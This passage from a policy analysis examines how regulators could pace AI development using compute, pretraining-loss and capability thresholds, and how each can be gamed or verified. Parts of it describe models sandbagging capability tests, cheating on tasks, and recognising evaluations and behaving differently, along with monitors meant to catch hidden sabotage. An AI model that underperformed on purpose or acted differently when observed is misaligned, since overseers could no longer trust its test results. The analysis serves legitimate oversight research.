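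The index score also depends on who calculates it. Anthropic's internal version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to another reference page, *Epoch AI*. Few results link the private tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes. A rule that used an index score as its trigger would have to specify the benchmarks and who runs them.

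### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has more meaningful units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays experts to do each task, uses the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) as the task's length, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits this curve for each model:

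ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human t minutes, and α and β are constants. If α is 4 and β is 1, the model has an even chance of success when log₂(t) is 4, so its time horizon is 16 minutes. It has a 12 percent chance of completing a 64-minute task. It has an 80 percent chance on tasks of about 6 minutes, and METR calls that length its 80 percent time horizon.

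The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model completes every two-hour task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

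METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

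Capability is also becoming harder to measure. Most of METR's earlier tasks took experts eight hours or less, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that such wide intervals overlap even for models that plainly differ in ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measurements show progress over several years much more clearly than the difference between one model and the next, and a limit on successor models requires knowing that difference.

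Longer tasks would help, but they require paying experts to spend days on each one, preferably several times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task in its earlier set of 228 tasks. For 29 percent of the tasks, those attempts gave no valid time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would matter a great deal if the limit came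 from an argument about how much human work a dangerous model could do, but less if a rule compared models on the same tasks, because it would affect them all.

Nguyen and Fithian also show that multiplying a time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. They estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They consider the exponential growth in horizons real, but a regulator should not assume that each doubling represents the same gain in ability.

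In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doubts that measuring capability by task length works at all for very long tasks. A person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a team can usually divide a month's work into parts. If models could divide work this way, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. A limit set at tasks of several hundred hours could then come too late. Cotra thinks dividing the work probably won't fully succeed, because planning how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months.

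### Forecasting six months ahead

The trend a forecaster chooses can decide whether a rule applies. Suppose a law prohibits training a model expected to have a time horizon above 60 hours, and a developer plans to finish its next model in six months. The best current model has a horizon of 27 hours. The forecast is:

future horizon = 27 × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. With these figures and METR's latest one, the forecasts are:

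| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon after six months | Time until 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Latest METR estimate, November 2026 | 86 hours | 4.1 months |
| 4.4 months | First part of 2025 | 69 hours | 5.1 months |
| 6.1 months | 2024 | 54 hours | 7.0 months |
| 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | 49 hours | 8.1 months |

The law would prohibit the training run if the forecast used either of the two faster trends, and allow it if the forecast used either of the two slower ones. The most recent trend rests on the least data, though it seems the natural choice. A developer could defend using the long-run trend by arguing that fast periods have not always lasted, and a regulator could not decisively refute this.

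Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful estimate can change. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20 percent chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be more than about 40. By 5 March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

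In November, METR measured 27 hours, close to her January forecast. But METR was using new tasks by then, so it isn't clear which of her forecasts was better. This would be a serious problem for a regulator, who would need to keep the old tasks long enough to judge a forecast but replace them before models could do nearly all of them.

Forecasts of particular milestones have moved even more. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its forecasters, gave this a 50 percent chance before 2029. In November, after METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected it to happen in 2027. A rule that depended on such a date would have had to change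 too.

### From test scores to real work

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the results of most of them. The people METR times have about as little background on the task as a new employee, so an expert who already knew the work would often be faster. METR's researchers have found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic check.

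The November tests included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

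Epoch AI got a similar result when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that its staff had needed to do. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts that infer a model's METR time horizon from its index score with figures OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an inferred horizon of 33 hours would therefore be reliable at OpenAI only on tasks of about an hour. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the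 forecasts implied.

Naam is right that a regulator should not read a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over, but his comparison does not show that the models are safe. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Models can evidently speed up research a great deal while failing at many of researchers' tasks, perhaps because programming and experiments take up so much of the work. Measuring the speed of research directly may therefore be more informative for a threshold on AI research than asking whether a model could replace an employee.

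### Errors in testing finished models

Testing a model after training removes the need to forecast its abilities, but the result still depends on how well testers elicit them. If testers choose poor instructions or give the model too little time, they will underestimate what it can do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has warned that rules based on capability depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to fill that role.

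In METR's elicitation procedure, testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards they check whether it had enough tokens to finish and whether it cheated. METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

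Whether a model seems able to do a task can depend on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail if it gets only one, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a working attack would be willing to make 50 attempts. Six failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail all six about a quarter of the time.

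Outside testers may also have less access than the developer. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 commentary on that model's release, suggested that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested the model without being able to turn off its refusals. It argued that such testers could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would later find, since users have much more time and can apply methods invented after the release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

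Scores can also be too high, because an automatic check may record a success when a model cheats on a task. When METR tested GPT-5, it had AI systems review the model's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model also made METR more confident in the results.

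Measuring some dangers requires tests on people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that compares how often novices with and without access to a model succeed at a simulated part of a biological attack. This comes closer to measuring the danger than a benchmark does, but it is slow, and the result depends on how well the novices use the model, so it has its own elicitation problem.

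Researchers have not established how large elicitation error typically is, but its effect on a threshold is easier to calculate. If better elicitation would raise a model's measured time horizon by 50%, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the original test understates the model's capability by about two months of progress.

### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could require developers to register a forecast before a training run starts. The forecast would include the planned compute, the expected loss and the expected scores on agreed tests after post-training, each with an interval. The developer would also apply the same forecasting method to its previous model, using only information available before that model was trained, and report how far off the prediction was.

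The regulator would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose a developer may start a run only if it puts the chance of exceeding 60 hours at 10 percent or less. If its forecast is as uncertain as Cotra's was in January, and errors in either direction are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, a median forecast of 86 hours implies a 73 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and a median of 49 hours implies a 36 percent chance. To be allowed to start the run, the developer would need a median of about 28 hours, which is barely above the figure for the best existing model.

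With forecasts this uncertain, a strict rule would allow almost no progress. Cotra was forecasting nearly a year ahead, so a six-month forecast should be somewhat more precise. A developer that improved its forecasting methods could also justify a larger run, which would give developers a useful incentive to improve them. The alternative to a strict rule is to accept a higher chance of crossing the limit and rely on tests during training to catch the mistakes.

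Those tests would use checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and can reveal some abilities better than others. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models are already close to the best post-trained ones on benchmarks of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. A regulator worried about AI research would therefore need the developer to give each checkpoint some standard post-training before the test, which also takes time. If a 90-day run continues at a steady speed while testers spend two weeks on a checkpoint from day 45, the model will have received 31 percent more training than the checkpoint by the time they report.

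A rule must also specify when to test. Anthropic's early policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, which would require a test about every seven and a half months. At double that pace, tests would be a little under four months apart.

Testing a model each time its training compute quadruples works less well within a single run. If a 90-day run uses compute at a steady rate, it reaches a quarter of its total on day 22 or 23, and the next fourfold increase is complete only when the run ends. There would be no tests for more than two months, during which the model would receive three quarters of its training. Testing at every 1.5-fold increase would add tests at about days 40 and 60.

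Effective compute can also miss improvements in post-training and tools, so Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months as well. Signatories to the EU code of practice carry out lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that they define themselves, for example by time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in a model's tools and users. This lets a company test when a model gains an important new tool, but it also lets each company decide how often to test.

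The interval between tests determines how early a regulator has to act. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. To be reasonably sure of stopping development before models reach 60 hours, a regulator would have to step in at about 34 hours if it tests every three months, or at about 19 hours if it tests every six. The best public models have already passed 19 hours.

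## How each measure can be gamed and how it can be checked

Developers supply most of the numbers that a rule on successor models would use. Once those numbers determine whether a company may train its next model, the company benefits from a low operation count, a high loss or a poor test score. It can get these results without lying, since a training method chosen for good commercial reasons can lower the count, and a hurried test can miss an ability the company didn't want to find.

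### Computation that a simple count misses

A simple count adds up the operations a developer uses to pretrain and post-train one model. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team describe three kinds of computation that this count leaves out.

The largest omission is usually distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". The developer trains the teacher, runs it to produce outputs for the student to copy, and then trains the student, but most policies count only the last step. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the compute. Meta also used distillation to train its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

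Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would cover too many models. If a teacher took 8 × 10^25 operations, even a tiny student model for phones would be above the EU threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests assuming instead that reusing a model cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A phone model trained with 10^21 operations would then count as 10^22, and a much larger student trained with 9 × 10^24 would count as 9 × 10^25. The factor of ten is rough because the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

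Distillation is a bigger problem for a reporting rule than for a hard cap. Under a reporting rule, a company can train a powerful teacher model, keep it in-house and release student models that each fall below the threshold. If everyone obeys a hard cap, nobody can train a new teacher above the limit, so students can learn only from permitted models and stronger ones that already exist.

Synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, causes a similar gap. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total, a quarter of them to generate data, would report only 9 × 10^24 if it left that quarter out. President Biden's order did not count such computation, while the EU counts it unless the data is publicly accessible. On its face, that exception lets a developer publish its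 data and subtract the operations used to generate it, though competitors could then use the data too.

Even if a compute count includes generating synthetic data, it leaves out the compute used to build the model that generated the data. For phi-4, that model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers also use models to filter and improve existing data, and Kimi K2's developers used them to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It is unclear how much of this work a regulator should count as training.

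Reward models can also take a lot of computation, since a developer may generate and score millions of answers to build one. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" with much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The European Commission lets providers leave out reward model training when they count a model's training computation. It could easily require them to include it, but it would need a way to divide the computation when one reward model helps train several other models.

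### Building on an existing model

A developer can also start from a model below the threshold and keep training it. *Defending Compute Thresholds* found it unclear whether Biden's order counted fine-tuning. It recommended counting fine-tuning that used more than 15 percent of the original training compute, because performance rose by a statistically significant 2 percent or so once fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent.

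Reasoning training has made the 15 percent cut-off look much too high. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. The model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 10 to 71 percent. The 15 percent rule would have counted this training, but a developer could probably get a large part of such a gain with 14 percent and count none of that compute. The EU guidelines and California's SB 53 avoid the problem by counting all of a developer's own later training.

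Compute thresholds work less well when companies build on each other's models. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If one company trained a published model with 30 percent more compute, and another did the same to the result, the final model would have received 69 percent more training compute than the original without either company exceeding the one-third threshold. A regulator could prevent this by counting all the compute used to train the final model, including by earlier companies, but it would need records from every company involved.

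Model expansion saves compute by adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. *Defending Compute Thresholds* estimates that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch, and would add the saving to the model's total. An expanded model that took 8 × 10^24 operations altogether would count as 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

These corrections bring the count closer to a model's real capability, but they lose some of the ease of checking that makes compute attractive as a measure. An auditor can estimate raw operations from chips and hours, but to apply the corrections, the auditor also has to know where the data came from, which models the developer copied and what the developer started with.

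### Training spread over many sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres makes the total number of operations harder for outsiders to see, though a developer that has to report its own total must still report the same figure. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud companies. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, pointed out that a customer could avoid such checks by dividing the work among three or four facilities. If a run of 10^26 operations were divided equally among four facilities, each would perform 2.5 × 10^25.

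The essay was cautious about how far training could be spread across sites, because chips training one model must constantly exchange parameter updates, and distance slows the exchange. Nobody then knew how many sites a developer could use, whether different companies could own them, or whether different kinds of chips could work together. But almost everyone in the field had a reason to solve these problems. Large companies wanted to pool their data centres and reduce the power needed in any one place, universities wanted to combine small clusters, and Chinese developers wanted to get more out of a limited supply of chips.

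Cloud companies could report each customer's use to one body that adds it up. That would catch a customer using its own name, but not one using several shell companies. A treaty based on chip registration is harder to evade. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, performing 10^26 operations in six months takes about 6,400 H100 chips. To stay within their limit of 16 chips per group, a hidden project would have to split them into 400 groups. Each group would be difficult to find, but buying the chips and connecting the groups over a network would give inspectors many more chances to detect the project.

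### Raising the loss without weakening the model

A limit on pretraining loss gives developers a reason to make a model predict text badly, which is fairly easy to do. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens.

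A small version of the trick would be enough. If one token in 500 contained the forbidden letter and the model assigned each of those tokens a one-in-a-billion chance, the average loss would rise by ln(10^9) / 500, or about 0.04, so a true loss of 0.70 would be measured as about 0.74. A developer could also train the model to reserve 5 percent of its probability for a meaningless token at every step, which would raise the loss by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. The developer could then delete the token before using the model.

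An auditor who read the training code would probably catch either trick, but ordinary design choices are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, instead of predicting only the next token. A company might do this for good reasons and get a model with a misleadingly high loss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that developers could avoid a loss limit in such ways with almost no downside.

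Measuring loss per byte would stop a company from gaining by switching to longer tokens, but the company could still get around the limit through its choice of training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in pretraining. If the limit used a test set made of code, as OpenAI did for its published figures, a company could leave code out of pretraining and add it later. It could also continue ordinary next-token training after the official end of pretraining and call it post-training. A rule would therefore have to define the stages by what the developer does, and auditors would have to test copies of the model from later stages too.

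Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could handle much of this by reading the pretraining algorithms and datasets, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. For example, if a short period of ordinary training on unrelated text cut a model's loss from 0.76 to 0.70, the original figure was clearly misleading. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice egregious cheating and improve the standard, but they worry about datasets that raise loss in ways that are hard to undo.

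Kaplan says that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss, even when measured honestly, is much weaker evidence that it is safe to continue training it.

### Scoring low on capability tests

Capability tests can also be gamed, because a model may fail only as a result of poor elicitation. A developer that would have to stop training after a high score can therefore keep the score low without falsifying anything, by testing the model with few attempts, short time limits and no specialised software.

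A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to test the model with the same tools its own researchers use at work, and to put at least as much effort into the test as it puts into getting the scores it advertises when it launches a model.

Outside testers have no reason to want a low score, but they may lack the time and access to establish that a model could not score higher. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, using ordinary remote access and 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could complete, and METR could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities from these tests. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and a small amount of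 evidence supplied by Anthropic. If that judgement had determined whether Anthropic could train a successor, Anthropic would have supplied some of the evidence for a decision in which it had an interest.

A developer can also evade a threshold more deliberately, by training the model to underperform. *Capability Elicitation and Sandbagging* describes 2024 research in which a capable model learned to score about as low as a much weaker one. Testers can try to recover a hidden ability by training the model further, but this requires changing its parameters, which most outside testers cannot do.

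Companies also have an incentive to raise scores, because high scores attract customers. A developer can raise a model's score by training it heavily on material resembling a benchmark, without making it equally useful for other tasks. A short research update in METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular programming benchmark's automatic tests.

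Inflated scores would make a pacing rule apply too early, and they can also distort the threshold. If regulators set the threshold using models trained to do well on the benchmark, a company could later stop training for the benchmark and score lower with an equally dangerous model.

New, secret tests make both kinds of manipulation harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests using problems that nobody has solved, so developers have no answers to put in the training data. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, already includes some. Unsolved problems are better for showing that a model has crossed a threshold than for showing that it has not. Solving one is strong evidence of ability, but failing to solve one is weak evidence of inability, because nobody knows in advance how hard the problem is.

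### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and some behave differently as a result. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026, in METR's collection) examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction.

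It is not obvious whether testing makes models behave better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. By contrast, peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that one recent model cheated much less when told that it was being tested. That work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that Hsu and Arnesen's result may not hold for every model.

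These studies mostly concern how models tend to behave, not the best they can do. Their findings are therefore a less immediate problem for capability thresholds than for rules that would let development continue once models pass an alignment test. A model that can tell the tests apart could behave well in an alignment test and still show its full ability in a capability test. It could also deliberately do badly in a capability test, but none of these results shows a model doing that to avoid a limit on training.

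More realistic tests and comparisons between test results and what models do in real use, which OpenAI has begun to track, would help. Outsiders can't make those comparisons without access to the company's usage records.

### Who can verify what

Chip owners and electricity suppliers can provide evidence about compute without help from the AI company. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 6,400 of them need up to about 4.5 megawatts, before cooling. Records of chips and power set an upper limit on compute, because a company cannot have used more operations than its chips could perform. Neither loss nor a capability test gives regulators a comparable limit. However, the records cannot show whether a cluster was training a successor model or answering customers' questions.

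Inspectors can use workload logs, which record what each group of chips was doing, to tell a training run from other work. The company writes the logs and could falsify them, so inspectors have to compare them with the power records or rerun a sample of the work. The logs also reveal much more about a company's methods than an electricity bill does.

OpenAI's loss figures come from its own codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note, so nobody else can repeat the measurement unless the company shares confidential code. An independent body could keep a sealed test set for measuring loss. The set would not have to be large. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 160,000 tokens would give an average with a standard error of 2 / √160,000, or 0.005. That is about as much text as one long novel. Because neighbouring tokens are related, a careful auditor would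 use several times more.

The test set has to stay secret because a company that knew which text the auditor uses could train its model to predict that text badly. With most benchmarks, the worry is instead that a developer will train on the answers and score too well, but under a loss limit that would only hurt the developer. The auditor therefore has to run the test without giving the company time to study the text, and without taking a valuable unreleased model off the company's premises.

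That is one reason for placing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it cannot publish some safety-related information, including details of its compute and training, but can let evaluators see it and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Kaplan also wants embedded auditors to verify measurements of models that outsiders cannot use.

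METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic was a clear improvement on earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. For the October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

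*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the arrangement began that it could not work. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

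The last objection is the strongest. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which suggests that METR's evaluators are willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. But a company has much more reason to remove an evaluator when the finding would stop a training run. A law could give evaluators access that the company cannot revoke and let them show the evidence to a regulator in confidence, but training enough people with the necessary expertise would take time.

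The table assumes that the rule limits training, so that the most damaging error is to miss a dangerous model.

| Measure | How well outsiders can check it | Cost of access | Most damaging undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Well for total chip use, less well for which model used it | Low for chip and power records, higher for workload logs and the origins of data | A powerful model whose teacher, synthetic data or additional sites are missing from the count |
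| Pretraining loss | Easily for the number itself, with difficulty for whether the developer raised it on purpose | Moderate to high: the pretrained model, a sealed test set, and the training code and data | A capable model that the developer has trained to predict the test text badly |
| Capability | Well for a high score, poorly for a low one | High: the model, the developer's best tools, weeks of expert work and sometimes permission to train the model further | A dangerous ability that testers fail to bring out before the company uses the model to build its successor |

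## Combining triggers, or limiting research instead of models

Training compute, pretraining loss and capability tests fail in different ways, so a rule could combine several of them. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds based on compute, capability and risk serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. They would use compute as a first filter, but consider it too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a developer may go ahead. They would make capability the key trigger, since a capability threshold could prompt fast measures such as a pause. Ideally, an estimate of the risk itself (the likelihood and severity of harm) would determine whether a developer may go ahead, if such estimates were reliable enough.

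Risk estimates would express different dangers in the same units. A company that sets one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons could accept ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without noticing. Lifland and colleagues think an ideal pacing rule would use a limit on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk (the chance of human extinction or something comparably permanent) per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

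A company that stayed exactly at that limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent. If the assessors' estimates were three times too low, the true risk would be about 31 percent. Lifland and colleagues would start with simpler rules, and they acknowledge that subjective assessments leave more room for government incompetence or abuse.

### Three training runs

Three invented training runs show what each trigger can detect. Suppose the best existing language models each took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and have a loss of 0.76 on an agreed test set. Three developers then plan the following:

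- Run A uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model on weather records and protein sequences.
- Run B uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a language model with algorithms six times as efficient as the existing ones.
- Run C gives one of the existing models another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings its total to 6 × 10^25.

Suppose also that Run A would produce a harmless model, while Runs B and C would each produce one that could automate much of its developer's AI research.

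A rule that counts only operations gets all three wrong if the threshold is 10^26. Multiplying by algorithmic efficiency raises Run B to 3 × 10^26, so an effective-compute threshold covers it. But Run A has the same effective compute as Run B if it uses ordinary methods, so an effective-compute threshold treats a weather model and an automated AI researcher alike.

Loss distinguishes those two. If the 2020 scaling law still held, a sixfold gain in effective compute would cut loss by about 9 percent, taking Run B from 0.76 to about 0.695, so a limit of 0.70 would stop it. Run A's model was not trained on text, so it would predict the test set very badly, if it could be tested at all. Run C stays at 0.76 because, as Kaplan points out, reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss.

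| Trigger | Run A (harmless) | Run B (dangerous) | Run C (dangerous) | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Flags needlessly | Misses | Misses | Before the run |
| 10^26 in effective compute | Flags needlessly | Catches | Misses | Before the run, if the efficiency estimate is right |
| Loss of 0.70 | Allows | Catches | Misses | As a forecast before the run, then as a measurement during it |
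| Test of ability to do AI research | Allows | Catches | Catches | Late in the run or after it |

Only the capability test gets all three right, provided that the testers elicit each model's best performance, and its answer comes last.

Flagging Run A might still be useful, because a test of AI research ability would not reveal whether training on proteins had produced a model that could help someone design a toxin. If compute is only a filter, the flag leads to a biology test that delays the developer by perhaps a few weeks, whereas a cap at 10^26 would prevent the run and the weather forecasts it would have made possible.

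Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would cover Runs B and C, but also every existing language model in the example. The regulator would still need another way to tell which of them was dangerous. The EU law covers only general-purpose models, so it would leave out Run A.

Run C is the hardest case, and a milder version has already happened. OpenAI's first reasoning models gained most of their advantage over GPT-4o from training and reasoning that barely changed the loss. An effective-compute rule could give reinforcement learning extra weight. If the extra training in Run C were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, the model's effective compute would be 5 × 10^26, well above the threshold. But the developer could find the right weight only by testing the model, or by assuming that this round of training would work as well as earlier ones.

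### How a layered rule could work

A layered rule would use the early, easy-to-take measures to decide which runs need attention, and capability tests to decide what happens to those runs. One version, with invented numbers, would have five steps.

The developer would first have to register any run that takes a model above 10^25 operations, and any further training that adds more than a tenth to the total since the last full test. All three runs qualify, including C, whose reinforcement learning adds a fifth. The developer would describe the data, the algorithms, the planned compute and any model it is starting from. An official could then see that Run A involves no text or code and require only a biology test.

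Before training starts, the developer forecasts the loss and the scores on agreed capability tests, with a range for each. The run can start with routine checks if the whole range is safely below the limit, and cannot start if most of the range is above it. Many forecasts would fall between these two cases because capability forecasts are still so uncertain. British safety law has dealt with a similar middle band since 1974. As Koessler and colleagues explain, a company whose risk is neither unacceptable nor negligible must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer in the middle band could likewise start training, but with tighter security and more frequent tests.

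The forecast would probably stop Run B or put it in the middle band. For Run C, the loss forecast is useless, so the developer would have to predict test scores from how earlier reinforcement learning affected them.

During the run, the developer tests checkpoints. Measuring loss takes so little compute that the developer can do it continuously, and if loss falls faster than forecast, the next capability test should happen sooner. Run C gives no such warning, so the developer would have to test it after fixed amounts of reinforcement learning.

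These tests have to cover models that the company never releases. The loss curve Anthropic published in December 2026 included three internal models, dated August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much higher capability score than Anthropic's strongest released model. A rule that required tests only at release would not yet have applied to any of the three.

Training would halt if a checkpoint crossed the capability limit, or if testers could not rule out that it had. The developer would then store the checkpoint securely and stop using it for research. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to decide after a test that the result was acceptable, so it matters that this condition is set in advance.

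Officials may also be slow to act. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests automatic circuit-breakers that halt progress once some measure crosses a threshold. These would suit a loss limit better than a capability test, because loss is a single number. With a capability test, the rule could still halt training automatically for two weeks while experts examined the result.

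The last step is to lift the limit once developers reach an agreed milestone, as in Pachocki's proposal. For example, their monitors might have to detect 95 percent of the sabotage attempts that auditors have hidden in a model's work. A vaguer condition, such as a convincing argument that the next model will be safe, would be easier to satisfy with good writing. Larsen and colleagues similarly say that a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. They think a loss limit could be part of an optimal set of pacing rules.

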